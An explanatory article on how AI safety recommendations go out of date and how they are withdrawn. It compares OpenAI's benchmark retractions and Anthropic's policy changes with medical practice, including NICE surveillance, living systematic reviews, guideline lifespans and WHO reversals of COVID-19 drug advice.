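# Retracting and deprecating outdated AI safety recommendations

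## What does it mean to withdraw a piece of safety advice?

AI safety advice is published guidance on how to build, test or deploy AI systems so that they do less harm. It appears in blog posts, research papers, government frameworks and company policies, usually on a web page with no expiry date. The evidence behind a recommendation can prove wrong, or the systems it concerns can change, while the page stays unchanged. Medicine and technical standards bodies have formal ways of marking outdated guidance and withdrawing it, but AI safety has no settled equivalent.

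A publisher can withdraw advice without marking the page that gave it, as OpenAI did with a coding benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 real programming problems that measure how well a model does software work on its own. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used the benchmark as one of several signs that a model had reached a "Medium" level of risk from autonomous behaviour. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the meantime. By July OpenAI had withdrawn that advice too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken and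 states, "We retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." Yet on 10 June 2026, more than three months after the February announcement, the 2024 page still presented SWE-bench Verified as the more reliable choice, with no notice that OpenAI had stopped using it, so a reader who arrived from a search engine could have followed the outdated advice in good faith.

### Who gives the advice, and why a newer page does not cancel it

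A recommendation is a published statement that someone should or should not do something, and guidance is a document that contains one or more recommendations. AI laboratories publish many of both, often without using the word "recommend". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that a model got better at mathematics when it was rewarded for each correct step of its reasoning. OpenAI also wrote there that it believed wider adoption of the method would have "positive alignment side-effects", alignment being the effort to make a system pursue what people intend. A developer could reasonably take that as advice, but someone compiling a list of OpenAI's recommendations might leave it out.

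Researchers also end their papers with recommendations, and may have moved to other work by the time new evidence undermines them. Industry groups publish shared practices for several companies, which are hard for any one member to amend. Governments also issue advice, sometimes without publishing it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a document has changed, because they never saw the first version.

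When old advice is still public, publishing a newer text does not withdraw it, because readers of the old page may never learn that the newer text exists. OpenAI's February 2026 post opens by mentioning the August 2024 release, but the older page can point to the newer one only if someone goes back and edits it.

Publishers have even less control over other people's pages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran the benchmark for its own public dashboard and checked its set-up by reproducing scores that OpenAI had reported. OpenAI can retract its recommendation, but it cannot edit that dashboard. Outsiders sometimes add warnings themselves. The research group Epoch AI labeled the older benchmark "Flawed" on its own page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but the label helps only readers who visit that page rather than OpenAI's.

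It can also be unclear how much of an old document a new one replaces. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations, and sets no fixed number that must fail before the whole guideline needs updating. One outdated recommendation can be enough to make the whole document outdated, while in other cases some recommendations fail and the rest stay current. If a successor document omits one of the 37, readers can't tell whether that recommendation was rejected or the subject was simply left out. It is safer to track each recommendation rather than the document as a whole, as publishers of living guidelines do when they revise individual recommendations as evidence arrives.

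### The vocabulary

Publishers use "withdrawn", "deprecated" and "superseded" loosely, but the differences matter to someone deciding what to do. The examples below show how a publisher might announce five different changes to this invented recommendation: "Before releasing a chat model, developers should check it for dangerous chemistry knowledge with the Alder test, a set of 200 questions."

| Term | What the publisher does | How it might read |
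|---|---|---|
| Supersede | Replaces the recommendation with a newer one that it names | "Replaced on 3 March by Recommendation 12, which calls for a supervised laboratory exercise." |
| Deprecate | Advises against new use of something that remains available, usually naming an alternative | "Do not begin new testing with Alder; use the Birch test. Alder stays online for comparison with older models." |
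| Withdraw | Declares the recommendation no longer in force, with or without a replacement | "Not in force since 3 March. We currently recommend no particular test." |
| Retract | Withdraws a publication because its basis was unsound from the start | "We retract the report behind this recommendation. A third of the answer key was wrong when we published it." |
| Reverse | Moves from recommending a practice to recommending against it | "Developers should not use Alder. Companies have treated a pass as proof of safety and skipped better tests." |

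The terms overlap. Every retraction is also a withdrawal, but a publisher can withdraw sound advice. Reversal describes the content of the advice, while the other four terms describe its standing, so a body can reverse its advice in a new document without changing the old one. This would be a silent change, which is a change made without a notice. A notice is a dated, public statement, attached to the original, that its status has changed and why. Standards bodies often indicate the change in status with just a label on the document itself.

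OpenAI's two announcements fit the table fairly well. In February, OpenAI deprecated SWE-bench Verified and named an alternative. In July, it retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro without naming a replacement, and said it hoped others would build better benchmarks. It also advised developers to "carefully examine results", but did not tell them to stop using the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, which dates the July post to the 8th, nonetheless reported a call for developers to "ditch" it. That reading turns a retraction into a reversal, though it is understandable when nearly a third of the tasks are faulty.

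### How medicine defines a reversal

Medical researchers have tried to pin down the last of these terms so that they could count cases. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared successive versions of guidelines that 20 societies of digestive-disease specialists published between 1990 and 2019. They required two conditions:

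- the most recent version recommends against a specific practice that an earlier version from the same body had recommended;
- the most recent version does not replace the old recommendation with a new diagnostic or therapeutic one.

The second condition distinguishes abandoning a practice from upgrading it. A medical society that replaces an older drug with a better one is routinely updating its advice, but one that tells doctors to stop and offers no alternative is conceding that the treatment was not worth giving. Gholami and colleagues found 11 such reversals among 129 guideline topics with at least two versions, and in 10 of them the newer guideline cited new evidence.

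They add that no agreed definition existed before theirs and that a different one would turn up different cases. Even in their own list, the line between withdrawing advice and replacing it is unclear. One of the 11 cases is Japanese advice to switch patients from warfarin, a blood thinner, to heparin before procedures with a high risk of bleeding. The later version suggested continuing warfarin or using a newer type of drug, which looks a lot like replacing the advice.

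OpenAI changed course twice in under five months, but neither announcement meets both conditions. In February the company recommended against a benchmark it had promoted, but it named a substitute. It named none in July, but it did not quite recommend against the benchmark either. Requiring both conditions suits a study looking for worthless treatments. For someone following AI advice, only the first matters, because a developer still using the old test has the same problem whether or not a new test exists.

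### Four reasons for a change

Readers need to know both that a recommendation has been withdrawn and why, because the reason determines what to do about everything already done under it.

The worst case is advice whose basis was unsound from the start. The faults that OpenAI reported in SWE-bench Pro, such as hidden tests that demand details the instructions never mention, were built into the tasks. The day after the February recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, including one whose tests would fail a correct solution, and pleaded with readers not to switch. When advice fails in this way, it is not enough to stop following it, because every score produced under it is suspect, and so is any safety decision that relied on those scores.

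Advice can also be reasonable when issued and later be overturned by better evidence. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis, based on a randomised trial in which fewer treated patients died. By 2018 its guideline cited nine trials in which the drug did not improve short-term survival, and it dropped the suggestion. Those results were not available in 2010. A reader who has followed such advice should stop the practice and review cases still under way, but has less reason to treat the earlier decisions as blunders. Telling this reason apart from the previous one takes judgement, because one small trial may have been too little to act on in the first place. Gholami and colleagues did not examine whether the societies had made their recommendations too early.

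Advice can also become outdated because the models, or the ways people use them, have changed. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since treatments and standards of care change but the human body stays much the same. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, it recalled that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the original in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions unaided. Advice written for chat interfaces may be useless for these newer systems and still be right for chat interfaces. A company running an older model would be making a mistake if it dropped a working safeguard because the publisher had withdrawn the advice for newer models.

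The last reason is a change in the publisher's priorities or politics. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, relaying a report in the Telegraph, said that the Trump administration had reversed its earlier request that American developers not share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before release. The newspaper described a softer stance on international safety work, which is a change of policy and not a finding about whether early testing helps. Such reasons are legitimate. Shekelle and colleagues list six situations that can call for updating a medical guideline, including changes in the values people place on outcomes and in the resources available for care. But a reader with different values or resources may sensibly keep to the old advice, and the withdrawal doesn't prove that the practice failed.

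Real cases mix these reasons. OpenAI said it abandoned SWE-bench Verified both because many of the problems it audited had tests that rejected correct answers and because the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. The faulty tests affect every score since 2024, while the effect of exposure depends on what each model saw. OpenAI had anticipated the exposure, warning in the 2024 release that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks. Publishers have an obvious incentive to say that circumstances changed rather than admit they were wrong, so it is worth checking whether the dates support the stated reason.

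### Advice to others and promises about oneself

A single company page can contain both advice ("developers should do X") and promises ("we will do X"). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a table with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next.

The columns can differ a good deal, as in the row on AI systems that could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models, and to share policy proposals with governments. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such harm by using or stealing the model. That would probably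 require security near the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide column unilaterally.

Withdrawing advice raises the question of whether it is still right, and anyone who thinks so can keep following it. Withdrawing a promise can harm those who relied on it, such as governments that held off from regulating or rivals that adopted something similar, and good reasons for the change do not undo that harm. A promise also puts pressure on the company that makes it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The essay describes one aim of these policies as a "forcing function", meaning that a company that has publicly tied its next model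 to certain safeguards will work hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The promise need not be unbreakable for this to work, but falling short must be embarrassing, and it is less so when the company can easily rewrite the promise.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 revision turned the more ambitious measures into recommendations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and neither depends on whether the safeguards were a good idea.

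None of the five terms in the table quite fits this change. Anthropic still argues for the stronger safeguards and has dropped only its commitment to adopt them regardless of what other developers do. An appendix keeps part of that commitment, on the condition that Anthropic can be confident other relevant developers are doing the same. Whether that part is in force therefore depends on competitors' conduct as well as the wording.

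## How quickly does advice go out of date?

Medical researchers use survival analysis to measure how long recommendations last, the same method they use in clinical trials to measure how long patients live after a treatment. The median lifespans they report range from two years to nearly six, partly because teams defined the end of a recommendation's life differently.

### Measuring a lifespan

Measuring how long a recommendation stays valid requires a start date and an end date, and neither is obvious. For a study of Spanish guidelines, Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2013), in *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, proposed counting from the start of the guideline's literature search, since that is roughly where the evidence behind the guideline stops. Their end date was the publication of the first study that could trigger an update, so a recommendation can expire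 years before its publisher notices. Other teams use the date the publisher replaces or withdraws the text, which measures how quickly the publisher acts as well as how quickly the evidence changes.

Some recommendations are still in force when a study ends, so researchers know only the minimum time they lasted. Researchers call these recommendations censored. Leaving them out would bias the result, because they are often the longest-lived.

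An invented example shows how the usual technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, handles them. A researcher follows five recommendations. The publisher replaces one after 100 days, another after 200 and a third after 300. A fourth came out late, so it is only 150 days old and still in force when the study ends. The fifth is still in force at 400 days. The method recalculates the surviving share at each replacement, counting only the recommendations still under observation at that age:

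- at day 100, four of five survive, or 80%;
- at day 200, two of the three still under observation survive, and 80% × 2/3 = 53%;
- at day 300, one of two survives, and 53% × 1/2 = 27%.

In general, the surviving share is the product of (1 − d/n) over all the ages at which a recommendation ended, where d is the number that ended at that age and n is the number still under observation just before it. The median lifespan is the age at which the share first falls to 50% or below, here 300 days. Averaging the lifespans of only the three recommendations that ended would have given 200 days. The method assumes that recommendations that drop out of observation would have ended at the same rate as those that stay.

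### Two years for COVID-19 advice

The largest of these studies, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 living guidelines published by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). It ran from March 2020 to August 2022, while NICE staff searched for new evidence every week. An updated recommendation counted as a new one, with its lifespan measured from the update. By the end, 954 had been updated or withdrawn and 228 were censored. The median lifespan was 739 days.

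| Recommendations | Number | Median lifespan (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 |
| How to organise services | 620 | 739 |
| Patients' experience of care | 110 | 733 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 368 |
| All interventions | 296 | 354 |
| Interventions: drugs only | 205 | 335 |
| Interventions: non-drug only | 80 | 775 |
| Prognosis | 10 | 328 |
| Resting on the committee's consensus | 1,074 | 739 |
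| Resting on mixed evidence | 48 | 669 |
| Resting on quantitative evidence | 60 | 321 |

Recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted less than half as long as those based on the committee's opinion. A field that has produced one trial is likely to produce more, and a new trial can overturn the advice. Where nobody is running studies, there is little new evidence to change a consensus, even if it is wrong. The difference also partly reflects subject matter. Of the 60 quantitative recommendations, 58 were about interventions, while the consensus group included most of the advice on organising services. Among interventions alone, the gap narrows to 205 days for quantitative recommendations and 354 for consensus ones.

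A quarter of the recommendations had ended by day 332 and half by day 739, but three quarters had ended by day 781, only 42 days after the median. Evidence on hundreds of separate questions is unlikely to mature in the same six weeks. NICE more likely retired recommendations in batches, which would fit McFarlane and colleagues' report that withdrawal was common among recommendations on organising services, which made up more than half of all recommendations. If so, the two-year median depends heavily on when NICE tidied up its pandemic guidance.

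An "update" in this study did not have to change the advice. McFarlane and colleagues classed 163 updates as minor, meaning that NICE could make them without a new evidence review, such as fixing a link or clarifying a sentence. These came after a median of 100 days, often because users had asked about newly published text. The 791 major updates included both withdrawals and new evidence reviews that left the wording unchanged. The study could therefore count a recommendation as expired even though NICE had reviewed and confirmed it. The totals don't separate such cases, so 739 days is not an estimate of how long the advice stayed correct.

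Ordinary guidelines have the same problem. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) examined nine guidelines that NICE had partly updated. It found explanations for 33 of the recommendations that had replaced older ones, and in 11 of those cases the explanation was a change in writing style. A new date on the cover also doesn't mean that someone has checked all the contents, since NICE had not formally reviewed the evidence for 71% of the original recommendations.

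### Why a review every three years fits badly

Outside the pandemic, guidelines seem to last longer. *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2012) estimates that whole NICE guidelines have a median lifespan of 60 months (95% confidence interval 51 to 69) and that 86% were still up to date after three years. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* (Martínez García, Pardo-Hernández and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that about a fifth of individual recommendations are out of date within three years.

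At three years, 14% of guidelines were outdated, compared with 20% of recommendations. One would expect the figure for guidelines to be higher, since a single bad recommendation can spoil the whole document. Different thresholds probably explain the gap. The 14% includes only guidelines that need a substantial update, and NICE acknowledges that the others often have small areas that could do with updating. The Spanish protocol counted a recommendation as outdated if just one study could prompt a change.

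The simplest model of decay assumes a constant rate, so that advice is equally likely to fail in any month however old it already is. If half of it is outdated after a time m, the share outdated after a time t is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

With a median of m = 60 months and t = 36 months, the formula predicts 1 − 2^(−0.6), or 34%. Alderson and colleagues found 14%. Uncertainty about the median explains little of the difference, because the formula still predicts 30% at 69 months, the top of the confidence interval.

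NICE guidelines went out of date slowly at first and then faster. About 5% of those still current went out of date in each of the first three years, and about 24% in each of the next two. Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) found a similar delay in an older American study, *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*. They assessed 17 government guidelines by surveying the original panels and searching for new evidence. Half were outdated after 5.8 years. The first tenth took 3.6 years to become outdated, but would have taken under 11 months if the guidelines still current had gone out of date at a constant rate.

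It makes sense that few medical recommendations go out of date in their first years, because a trial that could overturn one takes years to plan, run and publish. Part of the delay at NICE may also come from its timetable, since it reviewed guidelines three years after publication and so had fewer chances to discover an earlier failure.

Shekelle and Ortiz's team concluded that guidelines should generally be reassessed every three years, and 14 of the 35 methods handbooks cited by Martínez García and Pardo-Hernández's team recommend reviewing and updating them within two to three. The NICE figures suggest that a single fixed interval doesn't work well. At three years, about 86% of reviews would find nothing substantial to change. But about 42% of the guidelines that passed would need a substantial update by year five, so waiting another three years would be too long. It would be better to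 shorten the interval as a document ages, though NICE chose a different compromise, alternating quick and full reviews every two years. Any timetable would miss the few guidelines that go out of date early, so Alderson and colleagues wanted people outside NICE to be able to prompt a review.

Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, warned that reviewing guidelines on a fixed schedule can waste money in a slow-moving field and come too late in a fast-moving one. AI is plainly a fast-moving field. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months and its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five, so a three-year review would have come too late for both. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that AI advice doesn't stay current for its first few years, as medical guidelines tend to.

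### Old models in new studies

Evidence about AI can also be old by the time it is published. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026: 25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one laboratory report. For each study, Iacono counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the study's publication. The median was 281 days, and the middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478 days. In 35 of the 40, the developer of at least one tested model family had already released a successor. Only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model.

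The median lag was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. However, in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were already 455 to 722 days old.

Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the currency of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after systems have changed. A statement that a named model scored 68% in September 2024 stays true indefinitely, but the broader claim that "large language models achieve 68%", based on the same experiment, may be false within months. The claim therefore needs refreshing, not the whole paper. When a claim is important and likely to change, Iacono suggests rerunning a small, carefully chosen set of cases on a newer model.

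Findings from a single study can go out of date at different rates. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes Oxford University research that found AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. The participants used three models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had since replaced in ChatGPT with GPT-5.2. The error rate may well have changed with the model. The finding that people describe their symptoms badly could outlast several generations of models because it is partly about people, though a better model might reduce the problem by asking follow-up questions.

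Iacono's audit is small, and the author is open about its weaknesses. Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random, found candidates with the help of an AI model, and coded them alone, with no second person checking. All 40 included an OpenAI system, which may reflect the search as much as the field. The "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor, and the audit does not estimate a rate of decay. Its medians describe 40 papers and should not be used as lifespans of advice in the formula above.

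Larger audits support the general picture. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the models tested in 18,574 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because only 18.4% of the papers they could check in full gave a date of testing, and they assumed the rest were tested 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

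Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, which is how outdated results come to be treated as current advice. But they caution that a result isn't necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier. They did not rerun the experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change.

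Medical readers usually trust randomised trials most, but trials of language models often test outdated ones. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records on language models in medicine. Among those that named a model, the median randomised trial had tested one released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The researchers found that the choice of model contributed more to this gap than the time trials take. About 62% of the trials had tested a family that its developer no longer updated. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, although only 22 trials fell in that group. Future trials could narrow the gap if they let researchers switch to a newer model partway through.

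### Which AI safety advice should age fastest

None of these studies tracked AI safety recommendations, so any ranking of those recommendations is inference. Iacono proposes sorting claims by how sensitive they are to new models, which is untested but a sensible place to start.

Advice that names a particular test, tool or numerical threshold probably goes out of date fastest. It can fail because models improve, or because tasks leak or tests are faulty, as happened with OpenAI's two benchmark recommendations. Advice about a deployed product, such as which settings make it refuse dangerous requests, probably goes out of date almost as fast, because the company can change the product without changing its name.

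Advice that relies on what models cannot do is especially likely to go out of date. For example, a laboratory might recommend skipping a certain weapons test for small models because none of them can yet give useful help. The next small model may be able to, and readers of the old page will have no warning. Findings that a model can do something dangerous stay valid longer, because newer and stronger models will usually be able to do it too, unless their developers have added safeguards.

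Advice based on how models fail, such as their tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, probably goes out of date at a moderate rate compared with other advice. Models may still fail in the same way after the error rate has changed, so retesting a few typical failures would show more about whether the advice still holds than checking its publication date.

Advice about people and organisations should last longest, because it often depends little on what current models can do. Two examples are that testers should record the exact version they tested, and that the team that built a model should not be the only one to judge it. But advice to have a person approve everything an AI system does becomes harder to follow once the system carries out hundreds of steps on its own.

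Longevity is weak evidence that advice is good. NICE's consensus recommendations may have lasted partly because nobody was testing them, and vague advice lasts because hardly any result could contradict it. Many useful recommendations combine parts that go out of date at different rates. In "Test every new model for dangerous chemistry knowledge with the Alder test", the instruction to test models will stay valid longer than the choice of test. A publisher that issues the two separately can withdraw the Alder test without appearing to withdraw the advice to test models.

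## How does medicine keep recommendations current and retire them?

Reviewing medical advice on a fixed timetable means checking most of it too early and some of it too late, so medical bodies increasingly review a recommendation when something happens that could change it. Britain's NICE has written a single procedure for doing this. Where evidence arrives very quickly, researchers also keep "living" reviews and guidelines, which they continue to revise after publication as they search for new evidence. Both approaches allow for retiring advice as well as updating it, but research teams often start living documents and never formally end them.

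### How NICE watches its guidance

In October 2025, NICE replaced the separate surveillance procedures of its programmes with one process for all its guidance (NICE, 2025). Surveillance is the routine search for information that could change existing recommendations. It starts on the day of publication, when NICE decides how closely to watch each document or each group of recommendations within it. The process then has up to four stages.

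1. **Reactive monitoring.** All guidance gets at least this. Anyone can send NICE new evidence through a web form, and staff who answer enquiries pass on reports that advice looks outdated. NICE also checks alerts from the medicines regulator. A patient safety group gathers warnings from other sources, including coroners, who write reports when they think action could prevent future deaths.
2. **Proactive tracking.** For some guidance, NICE also lists particular events that it expects to matter and follows them. Examples are a trial under way, a cheaper generic version of a drug or a change to a drug's licence.
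3. **Surveillance review.** If the information might change a recommendation but NICE needs to know more, staff look for further evidence. They may search for new studies, consult former committee members, ask a manufacturer for data or check current prices. If the only problem is unclear wording, NICE can skip this stage and fix the text.
4. **Outcome.** NICE can update or amend the guidance, retire all of it, retire single recommendations, or move recommendations into another document. It can also keep tracking events, schedule another review or take no further action. If a newer version of a medical technology has appeared and the guidance remains valid, it can publish a supplement comparing the two.

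Suppose a NICE guideline recommends a drug only for use in research because the trials so far are small, and results from a large trial are due in 2028. When NICE publishes the guideline, it can plan a review for that year. If the regulator warns of liver damage in 2027, reactive monitoring should catch the problem before the planned review, and NICE can retire that recommendation while leaving the guideline's other recommendations in force.

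NICE's new process has no standard interval between reviews. NICE plans a review in advance only where the original evidence left real uncertainty that research could resolve, and schedules it for when results are likely. This avoids many of the fruitless checks that a three-year rule would produce. However, guidance without a planned review depends heavily on someone noticing and reporting a problem, and NICE carries out reactive reviews only as capacity allows. A recommendation that has become useless but not dangerous could stay in place for a long time, because it would trigger no safety alert and might attract no complaints.

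NICE's prioritisation board, which decides on its future work, makes some of the decisions about changing guidance, but the new process does not specify who makes the rest. NICE's previous procedure, *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate*, required two directors to sign off every proposal and stated that NICE published its surveillance decisions on its website. Under the new process, staff write a report on the evidence and the reasons for the proposed outcome, but NICE commits to publishing only a short summary, and only for topics that went to the board. The process also does not describe what readers should find where a retired recommendation used to be.

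### How a living systematic review works

A systematic review collects all the evidence on a question. Traditionally, the team searches once and publishes its findings. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a new study takes between 2.5 and 6.5 years to reach a published review, and that within two years of publication 23% of reviews are missing evidence that could change their conclusions. Researchers proposed living systematic reviews in 2014 to keep reviews current. In a living review, the team keeps searching after publication and adds important new studies as they appear.

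Review teams choose a search interval in advance, and some add triggers for an earlier update. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, a protocol from July 2026, schedules a search every six months and allows an earlier update when a regulator approves a drug or major trial results come out. Other teams search more often. In *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues (2022) describe a set of reviews on blood thinners for cancer patients for which they had searched every month since 2016.

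The work of keeping a review current can grow quickly. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, describe their review of people who caught COVID-19 without developing symptoms. They wrote a program that searched a database of COVID-19 papers every week and delivered 100 to 200 new records each time. Their first search round, in March 2020, produced 89 records to screen. The round in February 2021 produced 4,213, which overwhelmed the core team of seven. They recruited 20 volunteers and narrowed the review, dropping studies of single families and of hospital patients. They also published each change to their protocol so readers could see that later versions covered less than the first.

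Repeated updating also increases the risk that a result will look significant by chance, because researchers rerun the analysis each time they add data. Natarajan and colleagues describe methods that correct for this, but report disagreement about when a review needs them. The correction matters more when a significant result would automatically trigger a decision, such as changing a guideline, than when the review only summarises the current evidence.

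Readers may need several documents to understand one living review. Kahale and colleagues examined 279 publications from 76 living reviews and found that half were partial updates, which refer readers to an earlier version for the missing sections. Only 16% were full updates that could be read alone. The rest were protocols and first versions.

A team also needs to know when to stop. Murad, Wang and colleagues, in *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, argue that nobody can keep updating a review indefinitely and that guidance on when to stop was unclear. They proposed several triggers:

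- the evidence has become conclusive;
- the question matters less to the people who use the review;
- researchers do not expect new studies;
- the team no longer has the resources to continue.

*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting standard published in November 2024, repeats this list. Authors should state their plan for ending the living phase, or that they have none, and give the reason when they do end it. *Myokines as mediators of exercise-induced cognitive changes in older adults*, a 2023 protocol, already included such a plan. The researchers committed to at least five years of updates, but may stop earlier if the evidence is no longer very uncertain or the field is no longer moving fast.

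The reason a team stops updating a living review affects how much readers can rely on the last version. They can rely on it with more confidence if the team stopped because the evidence is conclusive. If the team's grant ran out, the last version may be out of date within months, and nobody will be checking. Readers couldn't tell which had happened from a label stating only that the review is "no longer living".

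### How often "living" fails

Many living reviews are never updated. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews from Cochrane, a leading international publisher of systematic reviews. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once. Twenty were still described as living, and six gave criteria for leaving living mode.

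De Silva and colleagues compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials kept for Australia's living COVID-19 guidelines. The reviews had already dealt with 118 relevant trials, but they neither included nor mentioned another 119 that were available. This does not show that their conclusions were wrong, because De Silva and colleagues did not test whether adding the missing trials would change them. Most of the six review authors they interviewed believed that their conclusions still held, but readers could not know this. One author said that the review needed no more updates but "there is no way to show that". Six of the 12 reviews that were updated reported changed conclusions, so readers of an old version had good reason to question whether its conclusions still held.

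The authors blamed lost funding, fading commitment and the work of screening. Delays at Cochrane made things worse. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Its website also gave authors no simple way to mark a review as retired. In 2016 Cochrane had proposed labelling reviews "No update planned", "Up to date" or "Update pending", with a reason for each label, but it never put the system into use. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living only in name "zombie" reviews and warn that they could damage trust in those that teams do maintain.

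During the pandemic, the medical journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a short alert when new evidence left a review's conclusions unchanged and a major update when it changed them. Readers could tell from the alerts that someone had recently checked the evidence and found no reason to change the advice, which they could not tell from most living reviews.

Other surveys found the same weakness outside Cochrane. Akl, El Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, studied the same 76 living reviews as Kahale and colleagues. Of the 19 that had a planned update interval and at least one update, eight had since gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the 76 carried a retirement notice in its latest version. The search ended in April 2021, and most of the reviews concerned COVID-19, so many were probably too young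 to retire. But Heron and colleagues searched in November 2022 and found 97 living reviews on COVID-19. Only 34 had ever been updated, and none included a clear statement that the review had ended.

These figures are probably worse than they would be in calmer fields, because teams started reviews during the pandemic emergency and lost interest as it passed. But AI safety also has fast-moving evidence and authors who soon move on to other work. Calling a page of AI advice "living" would therefore tell readers little unless the page also showed when someone last checked it.

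### One recommendation at a time

In a living guideline, a panel applies the same approach to individual recommendations. The panel usually relies on a living review for evidence, and Natarajan and colleagues point out that the guideline can continue only as long as the review does. They add that the reviewers and the panel need to agree in advance on how much new evidence should prompt a change.

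The World Health Organization's guideline on COVID-19 drugs, *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022), gives the advice on each drug its own date. The twelfth version dates from 16 September 2022, but its contents list dates the advice on corticosteroids to September 2020 and the advice on ivermectin to March 2021, while the section on the antiviral remdesivir was new. Readers can see which parts the panel had just revised, but not when it last checked the unchanged parts.

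Working at this level also lets a panel split a recommendation in two. In November 2020, WHO suggested not using remdesivir for any COVID-19 patient, however ill. By September 2022, it had more trial data and suggested the drug for people with severe illness and for those with milder illness at the highest risk of hospitalization, but still suggested not using it for people who were critically ill. The BMJ's *WHO strongly advises against antibody treatments for covid-19 patients* explains part of this change by reporting that, for every 1,000 patients taking remdesivir, there were 13 fewer deaths among the severely ill and 34 more among the critically ill.

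### WHO reverses its advice on two antibody drugs

The same version of the guideline reversed WHO's advice on sotrovimab and casirivimab-imdevimab. Both treatments are manufactured antibodies that attach to the coronavirus's spike protein and stop the virus from infecting cells. They can lose their effect if the spike changes, and the omicron variant, which spread worldwide from December 2021, had many changes in its spike.

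WHO had first recommended casirivimab-imdevimab a year earlier, as ASCP's *WHO Updates Recommendations For Monoclonal Antibody Treatment For COVID-19* (2021) reported. The timeline below also draws on WHO's list of versions, on *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, which accompanied the March 2022 update, and on Inquirer's *WHO 'strongly advises' against use of two COVID medications* (2022).

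| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2021 | WHO conditionally recommends casirivimab-imdevimab |
| 14 January 2022 | WHO conditionally recommends sotrovimab |
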